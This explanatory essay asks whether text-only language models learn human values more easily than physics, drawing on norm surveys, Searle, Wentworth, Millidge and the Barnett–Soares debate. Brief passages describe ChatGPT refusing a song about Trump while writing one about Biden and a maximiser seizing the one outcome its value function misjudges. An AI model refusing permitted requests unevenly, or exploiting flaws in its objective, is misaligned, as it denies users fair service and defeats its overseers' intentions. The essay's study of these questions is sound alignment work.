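# Are Human Values Easier Than Physics for Text-Only Models to Learn?

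## What the question asks

If everyone in a town comes to regard wearing shoes indoors as rude, then it is rude there, but their agreement can't change how much a shoe weighs. This difference matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they learn most of what they know from human writing. A text-only model learns from written text alone, without images, sound or physical action. People make and pass on their manners largely in words, so such a model might learn human values more faithfully than it learns how objects behave. The opposite guess is also reasonable, since physicists write down their laws with great care and few people do the same for their values. Much of the disagreement depends on which values, which physics and which sense of "easier" a writer has in mind.

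### What a text-only model learns from

Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "She left her shoes by the", it might give "door" a probability of 0.5 and "bed" a probability of 0.1. The model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually comes next, which is about 0.69 for "door" and 2.30 for "bed". The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce this penalty slightly.

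The program repeats this on an enormous scale. DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model from April 2026, was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. Even for GPT-3, a much older and smaller model, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that the training text equals 20,000 years of human reading.

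The text includes textbooks, novels, forum arguments, court rulings, tables of measurements, computer code and many descriptions of falling objects. The model never feels the weight of a shoe, drops one to see what happens, or gets a cold look from a host. Nothing in the procedure checks its predictions against the world. If most writers claimed that heavy shoes fall much faster than light ones, the model would lower its penalty by predicting that claim, at least in the contexts where people make it. It could still learn the correct law from physics books and keep it separate from the popular claim, because tracking who tends to write what improves its predictions.

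After pretraining comes post-training, in which developers shape how the model answers and acts, often with human or automated ratings. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek V4* model card (2026) describes question-and-answer pairs that the company's research team writes or generates, a small portion of which may be based on what users typed. Even if all of this material is text, somebody selected it to show the model what a good answer looks like. A finished chatbot's high score on a test of manners may therefore be partly due to its developer's choices, and only testing the same model before post-training could show how much.

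### Which values and which physics

"Values" covers at least four different things. A norm is a group's shared standard for how acceptable a behaviour is in a situation, such as the town's rule about shoes. A stated preference is what someone reports wanting, as when a resident says in a survey that she likes a shoe-free house. Her revealed preference is what her choices show she wants. For example, she may keep her shoes on whenever she is alone. Her idealised values are what she would want if she knew more, such as how much dirt shoes carry in, and had reflected longer, perhaps on why she minds what the neighbours think.

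"Physics" also needs dividing. Formal physics consists of physical laws and problem solving as textbooks and papers present them, such as calculating how long a shoe takes to fall from a shelf. Intuitive physics is the everyday ability to predict how objects will move, balance, collide or break, for example that a boot standing on its toe will topple. Causal structure means the facts about what would change if something else were changed. Shoe-free homes may have cleaner floors, but perhaps only because tidy people choose both. The causal question is whether a particular household's floor would get cleaner if the people living there took their shoes off.

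Four kinds of value and three of physics make twelve possible comparisons, and the answer may differ between them. The comparison most favourable to values seems to be norms with intuitive physics, because people complain at length about rude guests but hardly anyone writes that a boot stood on its toe falls over. The least favourable seems to be idealised values with formal physics, because textbooks print the laws, worked solutions and answers, while nobody can print the conclusions of reflection that people have not yet done. Stated preferences do better against formal physics than idealised values do, since surveys and reviews record them, though people contradict each other more than textbooks do.

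It is hard to predict whether text-only models will learn revealed preferences more easily than causal structure. Ordinary prose records both what people do when nobody asks them and what happens when somebody intervenes, but unevenly, though sales figures and reports of experiments are text as well. A writer who shows that a model predicts norms has therefore made the case for values in at most one of several comparisons, and probably not in the one that matters to someone who wants a machine to serve people's considered interests.

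### What "easier" can mean

One sense of "easier" is that a model needs less data. To test this, researchers would have to train a series of models on increasing amounts of text and see which ability appears sooner. Finished chatbots provide almost no evidence, because each has already been trained on more text than any person could read. Researchers would still face an awkward choice between counting all the text and counting only the text about manners and the text about mechanics.

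"Easier" can also mean that a model's output matches the target more closely, whether the target is a group's opinion or the path of a falling object. Most published scores measure this.

The remaining sense of "easier" is better performance on unfamiliar cases. A model might learn the shoe rule from a few thousand sentences and then misjudge a paramedic who runs in with her boots on. It might need vastly more text to learn mechanics, but then apply the same law to a shelf of any height. Physics would then be easier in this sense, even though values took less text to learn. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) partly tests unfamiliar cases. It crosses 37 behaviours with 15 situations to produce 555 scenarios, including doing a jigsaw puzzle at a job interview, which few people have probably written about.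 Many of the other scenarios, such as talking at the movies, are familiar complaints.

Knowing a value also differs from acting on it. A shoplifter knows that shops forbid theft, and a model could predict that hosts hate mud on the carpet and still steer a muddy household robot across it. Physics has no real counterpart to this gap, because physical laws don't require anyone's endorsement.

### How to read a score

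Strimling and colleagues' study shows how researchers usually measure how well a model's estimates match human judgments. In January 2023, 555 people in the United States rated the appropriateness of various behaviours from 0 to 9. Each person rated 50 scenarios, which gave about 40 ratings per scenario. The researchers later asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, five times per scenario to estimate the average American rating.

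Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variation in the human averages. This share is the square of the correlation, so the correlation was about 0.94. Xu and colleagues used the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the items.

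Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the model's estimate and the human average across all items. GPT-4.5's largest error was 4.70, for waving to a friend in one's own room, which it rated 3.02 and people rated 7.72. A model that rated every scenario exactly two points too high would still rank them all correctly and have a perfect correlation of 1, but its mean absolute error would be 2.

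Neither number means much until one knows how well people would do. The usual comparison is with the human ceiling, the agreement between two groups of people on the same test, which is treated as the best score one could expect of a model. Strimling and colleagues report figures that give a rough human benchmark for error. The standard error of a scenario's average, meaning how much the average typically varies from one sample of raters to the next, had a median of 0.32 points. If this variation follows a normal distribution, a second group of the same size would miss the first group's average by about 0.36 points on a typical scenario. A model with an error that small would predict the first group's average about as well as the second group would.

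Comparing a model with individual people sets a lower bar. Strimling and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 came closer to the group average than any of their 555 participants did. But the participants gave their own ratings and were not asked to guess the average. The researchers acknowledge this difference and defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness mostly report a shared standard, not personal taste. That argument has some merit, but a participant who sincerely sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus counts as inaccurate on this measure just for being in the minority. Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings of words with those of two OpenAI models, using agreement between pairs of individuals as their benchmark. On several dimensions, including how good or bad a word's meaning is, the models agreed with individual people at least as well as people agreed with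 each other. An estimate close to the average will often agree with people that well, because it lacks the personal quirks that a second person's ratings would add.

Raw scores can be misleading when two tests have different ceilings. Suppose a model's answers have a correlation of 0.6 with people's average answers on two tests, one about how rude various acts are and the other about how likely various stacks of boxes are to fall. Its raw scores are equal. But suppose also that two groups of people agree with each other at 0.65 on the rudeness test and at 0.95 on the box test. The model has then reached 92% of the ceiling on rudeness (0.6 ÷ 0.65) and only 63% on boxes (0.6 ÷ 0.95). It does almost as well on rudeness as a second group of people would, but it misses much of what people agree on about the boxes.

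The correction has its own problems. The ceiling depends on the survey as well as the subject, because chance differences between raters average out in larger groups. Doubling both groups would raise the 0.65 to about 0.79. A model can also exceed the ceiling, because both groups' answers contain noise and a model's need not. A model that had learned the true long-run average would correlate with one group's answers at the square root of the ceiling, which is 0.81 for rudeness and 0.97 for boxes. The invented model reaches 74% of this stricter limit for rudeness and 62% for boxes, so rudeness stays ahead, but by much less than under the original ceiling.

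Both tests in the example concern average opinion, but in many physics tests researchers score answers against what the boxes actually did. A model can therefore do better than every person. If most people share a mistake about how boxes fall, a model that repeats it will do well on the opinion test and badly on the outcome test. A rudeness survey has no such outside check, because the respondents' average is the right answer by definition. The scores also use different units, and there is no way to convert an error of 1.2 rating points into 70% of falls correctly predicted. Random guessing would already get 50% right if the only options were "falls" and "stands".

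A fair comparison would test a model on opinions in both domains or on outcomes in both. Either is possible because values have outcomes too. For example, one can count how many guests take off their shoes at the door and compare the model's forecast with the count. The comparison would also use a single model, with known training data, at the same stage of training for both tests. The tests would have the same answer format and the same odds of guessing right, their items would be about equally unlikely to appear in the training text, and each score would be reported with the highest score achievable on that test. Xu and colleagues meet several of these conditions. The same models and comparable groups of people rated the same 4,442 words for emotion, sensory experience and bodily action. But the study measured what words bring to mind, which is different from predicting a physical outcome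 such as where a box will land.

### Which models are still text-only

The hardest condition to meet is knowing what a model was trained on. Strimling and colleagues conclude that a grasp of norms can emerge from "linguistic data alone", yet GPT-4.5 and the three later models in their study (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) all accept images. Xu and colleagues chose to compare GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because of their training data, treating GPT-3.5 as trained on text and GPT-4 as trained on text and images. They note that OpenAI has published little about how else the two differ.

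Strong models that accept only text still exist, and most are Chinese models whose parameters anyone can download. In June 2026, the software developer Simon Willison reported in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026) that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 led all downloadable models on a widely used index of ability. It also ranked second on a web design leaderboard, which surprised Willison because he had assumed that such work required image input. According to Z.ai's documentation, *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model's August 2026 successor also takes only text and has the same base model, so all the gains came from post-training. Willison's *Introducing Hy4 Preview* (2026) describes a new Tencent model, also from August 2026, as text-only.

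DeepSeek V4 also belongs on the list, with better evidence than most. NVIDIA's model card *deepseek ai deepseek v4 pro 0813* gives text as the modality of the training data. This is stronger evidence than text-only input, because a model that accepts only text could in principle have learned from other material.

The list of text-only models is shrinking. DeepSeek's *Introducing DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) announced a new family of models with built-in visual understanding, and from 14 September 2026 the company redirected requests for V4-Pro to the new model. Researchers can still download V4 and run it themselves. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reports that Z.ai added visual understanding to its main line in November. Third-party catalogues are unreliable on which models are text-only. For example, SGLang's *Day-0 Model Support*, a dated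 list of new open models, tags GLM-5.3 as multimodal, which contradicts Z.ai's own documentation.

A weaker model may be the most useful one for testing what text alone can teach. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry lists Olmo 3.1, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released in December 2025, as a text model with published and documented base training data. Researchers can search that data for sentences the model might have copied, and can test the base model before any post-training.

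## The case that values are easier to learn from text

People learn many of their values from what others say, so a model trained on much of what people have said might learn similar ones. In a 2023 essay, Beren Millidge, who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, proposed how this could happen in the brain and what it would imply for machines. The essay is speculative, and Millidge expected many of its details to be wrong, but readers can examine the proposed mechanism step by step.

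### From talk to values

Millidge describes the brain as learning in two ways. Much of the cortex learns by prediction, and so builds a world model, an internal representation of how things work that is good enough to predict new cases. The language areas do this with speech and writing, much as a language model does with text. Deeper structures learn from reward, strengthening behaviour that led to food or warmth and weakening behaviour that led to pain.

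Reward determines most of a starving person's decisions. A person who is fed and safe gets few strong rewards in a day but still has to make decisions, such as whether to visit a sick aunt. Millidge argues that such a person falls back on their world model to work out what one should do. The answer comes mostly from the surrounding culture, because that is what the language areas of the brain have learned to predict.

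The world model can answer questions about values because people talk about conduct all the time. They explain what their neighbours did, judge it and lecture their children about it. A learner that has to predict this talk does better with a concept such as "rude", because that one concept helps with many predictions. For example, a child who has the concept can guess that her grandmother will frown at boots on the sofa and that her parents will bring it up later.

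The concept then comes to feel good or bad to the child. In a language model, and by Millidge's hypothesis in the brain too, a concept corresponds to a point in a high-dimensional space, and concepts that appear in similar contexts lie close together. Adults use "rude" near "bad" and "shameful". The child's reward system already responds to "bad", and it extends that response to nearby concepts. Praise and scolding strengthen the link, until she dislikes being rude even when nobody is there to object.

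Millidge thinks most propaganda exploits the same mechanism. If people keep mentioning two policies together, someone who likes one will start to like the other, even if the two are logically unrelated. The account also helps explain why people hold values that contradict each other and sometimes drop one after a single conversation, which would be strange if each person had a fixed list of goals.

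If humans form value concepts by predicting language, then a machine that learns to predict similar language should form similar concepts. Millidge believed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, already had a sophisticated grasp of human value concepts, and that larger models trained on more complete collections of human writing would come even closer to them. Getting a model to act on these concepts was a separate and much less certain matter, which Millidge returned to in a 2024 essay.

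Millidge cited ChatGPT as early evidence because it would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but refuse to write one about Donald Trump. Millidge doubted that OpenAI's raters had ever scored such songs, and suspected that the model had generalised from a broad association of one party with good and the other with bad. If so, approval spread between neighbouring concepts in the model as the essay says it does in people. This explanation is hard to check because OpenAI kept the ratings confidential. ChatGPT's behaviour also reflects both pretraining and post-training, so the example can't show how much of the pattern came from text alone.

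A bigger worry is how closely a text-only model's data resembles a child's. A child hears tones of voice and gets hugged, fed and sent to her room. Millidge knew this and thought the difference might even help, because innate rewards often pull people away from the values they profess, and a machine without those rewards could live up to them. But the argument then supports the claim that text teaches norms and stated preferences, and offers little evidence about the preferences people reveal when they give in to temptation.

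Millidge's sharpest disagreement was with Steven Byrnes, whose work inspired much of the essay. Byrnes holds that anyone who wants to understand human values should study the innate reward circuits. Millidge replies that the values worth giving to a machine are mostly ones that people abstract from language as they grow up. If Byrnes is right, people start with reward circuits that a text-only model lacks, and the model may learn different values from the same sentences.

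### Messy but compressible

Millidge claims that values are messy but "highly compressible", meaning that a description much shorter than the full list of judgements can reproduce most of them. Millidge does not think values form a tidy system that philosophers could discover, and compares the hope of finding one to the search for a grammar that explains every quirk of a language.

Strimling and colleagues collected 555 average ratings, one for each combination of 37 behaviours and 15 situations. If each rating were just a score for the behaviour plus a score for the situation, 52 numbers would be enough to reproduce them all. Real manners are less regular. A funeral setting lowers the rating for laughing far more than the rating for reading, so a good short description would need extra terms and some exceptions. It could still be much shorter than the full list of ratings. English is similar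 in that nobody has written down a complete grammar, but children and language models still learn to produce grammatical sentences.

Compression matters because a model can lower its prediction error on thousands of different sentences by representing one regularity they share, so pretraining tends to find such regularities. Physics has them too. The compressibility of values is therefore a reason to expect that a model can learn them, but not yet that it will learn them more easily than mechanics.

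### Would a machine arrive at the same concept?

*Alignment By Default*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020), gives a reason to think that a machine that predicts human talk very well would also divide the world up in ways people recognise. It could do otherwise. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they do, so their values must be in there somewhere, but nobody could point to them. Similarly, a simulation of every molecule in a forest contains trees but has no part that stands for "tree".

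Researchers have found that neural networks built for prediction, by contrast, often do have a simple internal marker for trees, such as a single artificial neuron or one direction in the space of their activity. Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, a concept that keeps only the information about a thing that matters at a distance. The size of a tree may matter to someone across a field, but the exact position of each molecule in its bark does not. Any learner with limited capacity benefits from such summaries, so learners with very different designs should converge on them.

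Wentworth expected "human" to be a natural abstraction too, and thought that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He therefore gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive learning systems, including neural networks, would form a simple internal representation of human values. He gave only about a 10% chance that an AI system would form such a representation and then come to pursue those values without any special effort.

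He had considerable doubts even about the 70%. His main doubt was whether a property of a thing behaves like the thing itself, since values are something humans have, whereas a tree is an object. He also acknowledged that natural abstraction might be the wrong way to think about the problem. Because nobody knows what sort of object human values are, researchers might look directly at their representation in a network and not recognise it.

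Wentworth later narrowed the claim. He became more confident, at 85% or above, that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but he was less certain about the values themselves. His main doubt was that values differ widely between distant cultures. The narrower claim gives little support to the view that values are easier to learn than physics. Trees and cars are physical objects, so natural abstractions of this kind would help a text-only model learn about the physical world at least as much as about what people want. The original argument also applies to anything that learns to predict the world, not just to models trained on text.

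### What GPT-4 could already do

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4 had settled part of the question. He was criticizing writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had long warned about advanced AI. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had stressed that human value is too complex for anyone to write down as a formula. Barnett thought GPT-4 had made this obstacle look smaller than MIRI had suggested.

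Barnett's claim was about having a function that anyone can consult to find out how good or bad an outcome is. This requires more than a system that understands human values, because even one that understood them perfectly could lie or stay silent, but it doesn't require a system that cares about them. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared, nor did he accuse MIRI's writers of saying that an advanced AI would fail to understand people, which they had never said. GPT-4 answered openly when people asked it about values, and Barnett judged that its answers came close to those of an average person. In the near future, developers could put such questions to a successor that also handled images and use its answers as an adequate substitute for human judgement.

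Barnett's evidence was mostly what anyone could see by talking to GPT-4. He did not report a test in which the model and a sample of people judged the same outcomes. GPT-4 had also gone through post-training, and Xu and colleagues treat it as a model that learned from images as well as text. So the abilities he observed in the finished product only suggest what it had learned from text alone.

Nate Soares of MIRI replied that Barnett was looking at the easy part. Soares accepted that GPT-4 would know to call an ambulance if Alice were in labour and the car had a flat tyre. The hard part, he wrote, is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", and no number of sensible answers to such dilemmas will do that.

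Suppose a function scores a thousand possible outcomes and agrees with people about 999 of them, but gives the highest score to one that people would hate. Someone who checks outcomes at random will find the mistake about once in a thousand tries, but a machine that searches all thousand for the highest score will pick that outcome every time. A stronger search is more likely to find the mistake, so it helps less that the function is right about almost everything else.

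Barnett answered that this understated GPT-4's grasp of moral nuance, which went much deeper than the case of Alice. He said GPT-4 could single out such concepts nearly as well as ordinary people can. He asked Soares to name something people could do in this area that models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028.

Soares replied that ordinary people can't do it either, at least not directly and not in a form that would be safe to give to a superintelligent machine. He thought careful people might manage it indirectly, for example by building a machine that defers to what humanity would want after long reflection. He did not expect an upcoming model trained only on data from before 1991 to come up with such an indirect scheme when asked what superintelligent machines should do, though he said this would be only a loose test of the relevant ability.

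Barnett and Soares disagreed less about GPT-4 than about what it would take to specify values. Barnett was talking about the ordinary judgements that people make and can report, which are mostly norms and stated preferences, while Soares meant something much closer to idealised values. Barnett's point holds up well for ordinary judgements, since a model does seem able to learn a great deal of everyday moral judgement without anybody programming it in. But Soares also asked why it should matter that GPT handles ethical dilemmas about as well as it handles other tasks. If a model is about equally good at ethics and physics, its skill with dilemmas shows that it learned a lot from its training data, but not which subject was easier to learn.

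### Facts that people make by talking

The case that values are easier to learn than physics depends on some difference in how the two relate to language. The philosopher John Searle described one in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), observing that some facts are facts "only by human agreement". Whether a piece of paper is a five-dollar bill depends on people treating it as one, whereas Mount Everest has snow near its summit whatever anyone thinks. Facts that depend on agreement are still facts, so anyone who denies that the paper is a five-dollar bill is wrong.

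Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, offers a rough test for telling these apart, which is whether the fact could have existed if there had never been any conscious beings. The gravitational attraction between the Earth and the Moon could have, but money could not. He illustrates facts like the existence of money with a village that builds a wall around its houses. The wall eventually crumbles to a line of stones, but people still treat the line as a boundary they mustn't cross. The stones keep people out only because everyone accepts that they mark a boundary, whereas the wall did so by its height. Searle's general formula is that X counts as Y in context C.

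Searle argues that facts about touchdowns and duties need language because they aren't present in the physical scene. A dog with good eyesight can watch a man carry a ball across a line, but it can't see a touchdown, because that requires representing the event as worth points under a set of rules. Similarly, if one person promises on Monday to help another on Friday, the promise still binds on Wednesday night while both are asleep, and Searle holds that only some symbolic representation can keep it in force. A text-only model is in nearly the opposite position to the dog. It has never watched a ball cross a line, but its training text may include the rulebook and a century of match reports.

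In a later lecture, *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle goes further and claims that people create and maintain all their institutions through statements that make something true by representing it as true. A chair adjourns a meeting by announcing that it is adjourned. The statements that maintain an institution can be much less formal. Russian revolutionaries, for example, wanted everyone to say "comrade" because the old forms of address helped maintain the old ranks.

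Text can be part of what a model learns about, as well as a report of it. When two people sign a lease, the document helps to create the duty to pay rent. A model trained on that lease learns from part of the institution itself, whereas even an accurate sentence about the Moon's gravity contributes nothing to that gravity. Predicting what most people say is also a more reliable way to learn manners than physics, because manners depend on what people agree on. If the people in a town agree that wearing shoes indoors is rude, then it is rude there, but if they agree that heavy shoes fall much faster than light ones, they are wrong, and so is a model that repeats the claim.

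Searle's theory gives this view only limited support. It is about institutions and the rights and duties that come with them, but most of what people value, such as a quiet evening or a friend's company, isn't an institution. He also points out that nobody's agreement creates the attitudes behind an institution. Money exists because people think of certain things as money, but whether a given person thinks so is a fact about that person. Likewise, whether the townspeople really accept the shoe rule is a fact about them that a text can get wrong.

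### Norms as learned approval

Searle's favourite examples are money and marriage. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, who work mainly at Google DeepMind, come much closer to everyday manners in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026). They model a person as something like a language model that decides what to do by predicting what a similar person would do in a similar situation.

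They define norms in terms of conventions and sanctions. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent, and that would have been different had the precedent been different. A sanction is anything that conveys social approval or disapproval. A behaviour is normative when a convention of sanctioning encourages it and that convention holds among strangers, which excludes one family's way of celebrating birthdays.

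Sanctions also have a formal definition based on prediction. Let c be the situation, a the approved action and a′ the alternative. A message s from other people is a sanction if p(a′) > p(a) in c without s, but p(a′) < p(a) once s is added. Suppose a guest would have kept her shoes on with probability 0.6 and taken them off with probability 0.4. Then she overhears the host's sister complaining about the last visitor's boots, and the probabilities become 0.2 and 0.8. The complaint is a sanction even though nobody has rewarded or punished her. Leibo and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately. The prime minister never hears about it, but the friend learns something about how prime ministers ought to behave.

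If norms consist of this, so does much online writing. An angry post about guests who keep their shoes on is an act of disapproval, and a model that trains on it changes its predictions much as a reader might. According to the theory, the content of norms is also largely arbitrary, like the sound of the word "dog". Nobody could work out from floors and shoes alone whether a town has a shoe rule. A learner has to get the rule from other people, so a model's lack of eyes and hands is less of a handicap for learning norms than for learning how boots topple.

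However, the theory should not count as independent evidence that text is enough, because Leibo and colleagues assume that a language model trained on enough of a culture's writing is a good stand-in for what adults in that culture share. They mainly argue that their theory explains the known features of norms more simply than theories in which people maximise rewards. That could be true even if the language model were a poor stand-in.

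The arbitrariness of norms is also hard to reconcile with the idea of natural abstractions. If the content of norms could easily have been otherwise, learners have no reason to converge on it unless they learn from the same culture. A supporter can keep both ideas by applying them to different things. Any good predictor of human behaviour might find the general concept of a norm, while the shoe rule is local knowledge that has to come from local people. The case for text then depends heavily on whose writing the model learns from.

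### Made in language but not all written down

The philosophical argument is roughly that people make and maintain norms through language, and a text-only model learns from an enormous amount of language, so its training data contains the norms themselves. The weak point is the word "language", because most language is not writing, and some of what these theories count as language isn't even speech.

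Searle's own examples show the gap. He uses "language" in a broad sense that covers any way of symbolising a status. In the later lecture, he describes colleagues who say they had better not decide anything until Sally arrives. They make her the boss by treating her this way, although nobody has ever called her that and no document need record it. He adds that institutions tend to work best when people are unaware of them, and people seldom write about what they haven't noticed. In the 2006 article, he discusses countries such as Egypt, where many people own land without a deed. Their neighbours know who owns each field and respect that ownership. A model might learn from an economics book that such arrangements exist and still be unable to find out who owns a particular field.

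Some critics think institutions need less language than Searle claims, even in his broad sense of the word. Hindriks, in *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World*, argues that Searle overestimates the role of language in institutions. Tieffenbach quotes a similar complaint from the philosopher Colin McGinn, who asks why it isn't enough for everyone to regard certain things as money and use them that way, without anybody saying so. If McGinn is right, shared thoughts are enough to make something money, and much of what people write about money describes it rather than helping to create it.

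The theory of appropriateness has the same gap. It separates explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, which they can't put precisely into words. How close to stand during a conversation is an implicit norm. People in one culture mostly agree about when someone is standing too close, but they learned this from examples and could not write down the rule. That alone does not prevent a text-only model from learning the norm, since it also learns from examples. But novels describe characters leaning in too far and others edging away without giving the distance, which the reader needs to learn the norm.

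Smiles and frowns raise a related difficulty. Leibo and colleagues count them as sanctions, but in their formal model everything that happens reaches the simulated person as English text. At a real dinner party, no one transcribes these signals. When people maintain a norm with a look or a half-step backwards, a text-only model has to rely on whatever somebody wrote about it, much as it does with a falling boot.

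The inference is therefore strongest for norms that people make or enforce in writing, through laws, contracts, forum rules and online reviews, and weakest for those they maintain without discussing them. Even written norms may be a misleading guide to values, because what people tell each other to value can differ from what they do value, as Wentworth's *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025) argues.

This objection can be tested without comparing manners with mechanics. Researchers could ask one group of people how often others put each norm into words, ask a second group how acceptable various breaches of each norm are, and have a text-only model predict the second group's answers. If writing gives the model part of the norm itself, its errors should be smallest for norms that people spell out and should grow as enforcement becomes more silent. If the errors are about the same throughout, either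 the examples scattered through ordinary prose teach more than this objection implies, or the model learns manners in a way that has little to do with Searle's account.

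## The case that physics is easier to learn from text

People probably write more about manners than about mechanics, but text about mechanics should be easier to learn from because the main laws are short, a computer can check many of the answers, and textbooks from different countries agree with each other. These are good reasons to expect a text-only model to do well at formal physics, but much weaker reasons to expect it to predict how a boot topples.

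### The length of a description

Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², gives the force F between two bodies in terms of their masses m₁ and m₂, the distance r between their centres and a constant G. This short equation applies to a falling shoe, the Moon's orbit and the tides. Nobody has found a similar equation for manners. Stating how acceptable each behaviour is in each situation in each society seems to require a very large table.

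Description length makes this comparison more exact. Suppose someone wants to send data D to a friend in as few bits as possible. She can first send a theory T, then whatever else the friend needs to reconstruct the data. The total is L(T) + L(D|T), the length of the theory plus the length of the data given the theory. Sending the theory helps only if it shortens the rest of the message by more than its own length. If the theory gives an outcome probability p, encoding that outcome takes about −log₂ p bits, so an outcome with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit. Pretraining penalizes models by the same quantity, in different units, so a model that predicts text well could also compress it well.

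For example, Strimling and colleagues' table contains 555 average ratings of American manners. Rounded to the nearest tenth on the scale from 0 to 9, each rating has 91 possible values and takes about 6.5 bits, so the whole table takes about 3,600 bits. The sender could instead send 52 scores, one for each behaviour and each situation, and let the friend predict each rating from the scores for its behaviour and situation. The sender would then also send a correction for each prediction. If the predictions were never off by more than 0.7 points (an invented figure), each correction would take about 3.9 bits and the total would fall to about 2,500 bits.

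A table of 555 fall times, recorded just as finely, would shrink much more, because the friend could calculate each time from the height of the shelf. If the measurements were never off by more than one step, the corrections would take about 1.6 bits each, or 880 in all, plus one line for the formula. The gap also widens as the tables grow. Another thousand shelves would need no new formula, whereas another society may need its own 52 scores and its own corrections. Societies share many norms, so describing a hundred of them would take far less than a hundred times as many bits, but the description would keep growing.

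The best-known argument that human judgements need a long description is a story in Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building has a device that brings about a chosen outcome by resetting time whenever something else happens. The device doesn't understand English, so he sets it to maximise her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each fix leaves other disasters possible, so the wish grows into a giant table of his judgements about every possible course of events.

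Even a complete list of ways to die would not be enough, because the user cares about more than his mother's survival. He would rather she escaped without burns or trauma. He would accept the family dog's death to save her but would prefer to avoid it, and he might hesitate over the death of a convicted murderer. Yudkowsky grants that a finite message could describe all the judgements a person would make, but adds that "just because this complexity is finite does not make it small".

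In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the essay because people were citing it as proof that he and MIRI had expected superintelligent machines to struggle to understand or predict human values. He calls that reading false and points out that the device in the story isn't an AI. His point was about the algorithmic complexity of values, which he thinks matters for how much developers have to get right about a machine's goals. Anyone who uses the essay to argue that values are hard to learn from text therefore has to add the premise that things with longer descriptions are harder to learn, which Yudkowsky doesn't supply.

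Learning theory gives that premise some support. Suppose the correct rule takes L bits to describe, and a learner always picks a rule of at most that length that fits all its examples. After about (L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, the rule it picks will, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, be wrong on less than a fraction ε of new cases. For an error below 1% with 95% confidence, a rule of 100 bits needs at most about 7,000 examples, and a rule of 100,000 bits needs at most about 7 million. So a shorter rule can take far less data to learn, but even 7 million is tiny next to the trillions of tokens in a modern model's training text. The result also assumes accurate, independent examples drawn from the same mix of cases the learner will face later, conditions that ordinary writing about conduct is unlikely to meet.

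In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the post that set out his case about GPT-4, Barnett wrote that the complexity of value is mostly just a reason for developers to have a machine learn human values instead of programming them in by hand. He quoted a similar point from MIRI's own technical agenda, that a programmer can't realistically write a rule for recognising cats in images but can build a system that learns one. It is also not certain that values have a long description. Yudkowsky's measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output, and no general method can find that length. Newton showed that gravity has a short description by writing one down, but the failure to find one for values is only weak evidence that none exists.

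Compactness is therefore a fairly good reason to expect that a model needs less text to learn formal physics and will handle unfamiliar problems better once it has learned the laws. It helps much less with intuitive physics, because the laws are short partly by leaving out the particulars of each situation. Predicting which way a boot will fall when stood on its toe requires knowing its shape, how its weight is distributed and how well the floor grips it. A sentence such as "he stood the boot on its toe" contains none of this, so a model could know every law of mechanics and still have nothing to apply them to. People rely on rough expectations from years of watching and handling objects, which nobody has reduced to a short statement.

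### Answers that a program can check

Many physics problems have answers that a program can check, so developers can use them in post-training through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method starts with a collection of problems and their answers. For example, one problem might be to calculate how long a shoe takes to fall from a shelf 1.8 metres high without air resistance, which is about 0.61 seconds. The model writes, say, eight solutions, with some randomness so that they differ. A program checks the final answer in each and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

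Suppose two of the eight are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct solutions score 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. In a common version of the method, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong solutions less likely, in proportion to these differences. After many thousands of problems, the model more often writes working that leads to correct answers.

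This training can undo mistakes that the model learned from text. If the model has learned the popular belief that heavy shoes fall much faster than light ones, some of its solutions will use the shoe's weight and get the wrong fall time. Training makes those solutions less likely, no matter how many people have repeated the belief. Physics also offers ways to check an answer without an answer key. For example, the equations for falling bodies and a separate calculation from the conservation of energy both give the shoe a final speed of about 5.9 metres per second.

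If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A solution can also reach the right number through bad reasoning and still get the full reward. Because this training happens after pretraining, the rewards add information that the original text may not have made clear. A high physics score after such training is therefore evidence of what a model can learn from text plus a checker, rather than from text alone.

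John David Pressman, who has built training pipelines for language models, says that an AI system's dealings with the world will tend to correct its wrong ideas about physical principles, but there may be nothing in its surroundings to correct its wrong ideas about human values. For example, a robot that misjudges the weight of a box will drop it, but a robot could act on a slightly mistaken idea of kindness for years without anything obviously going wrong.

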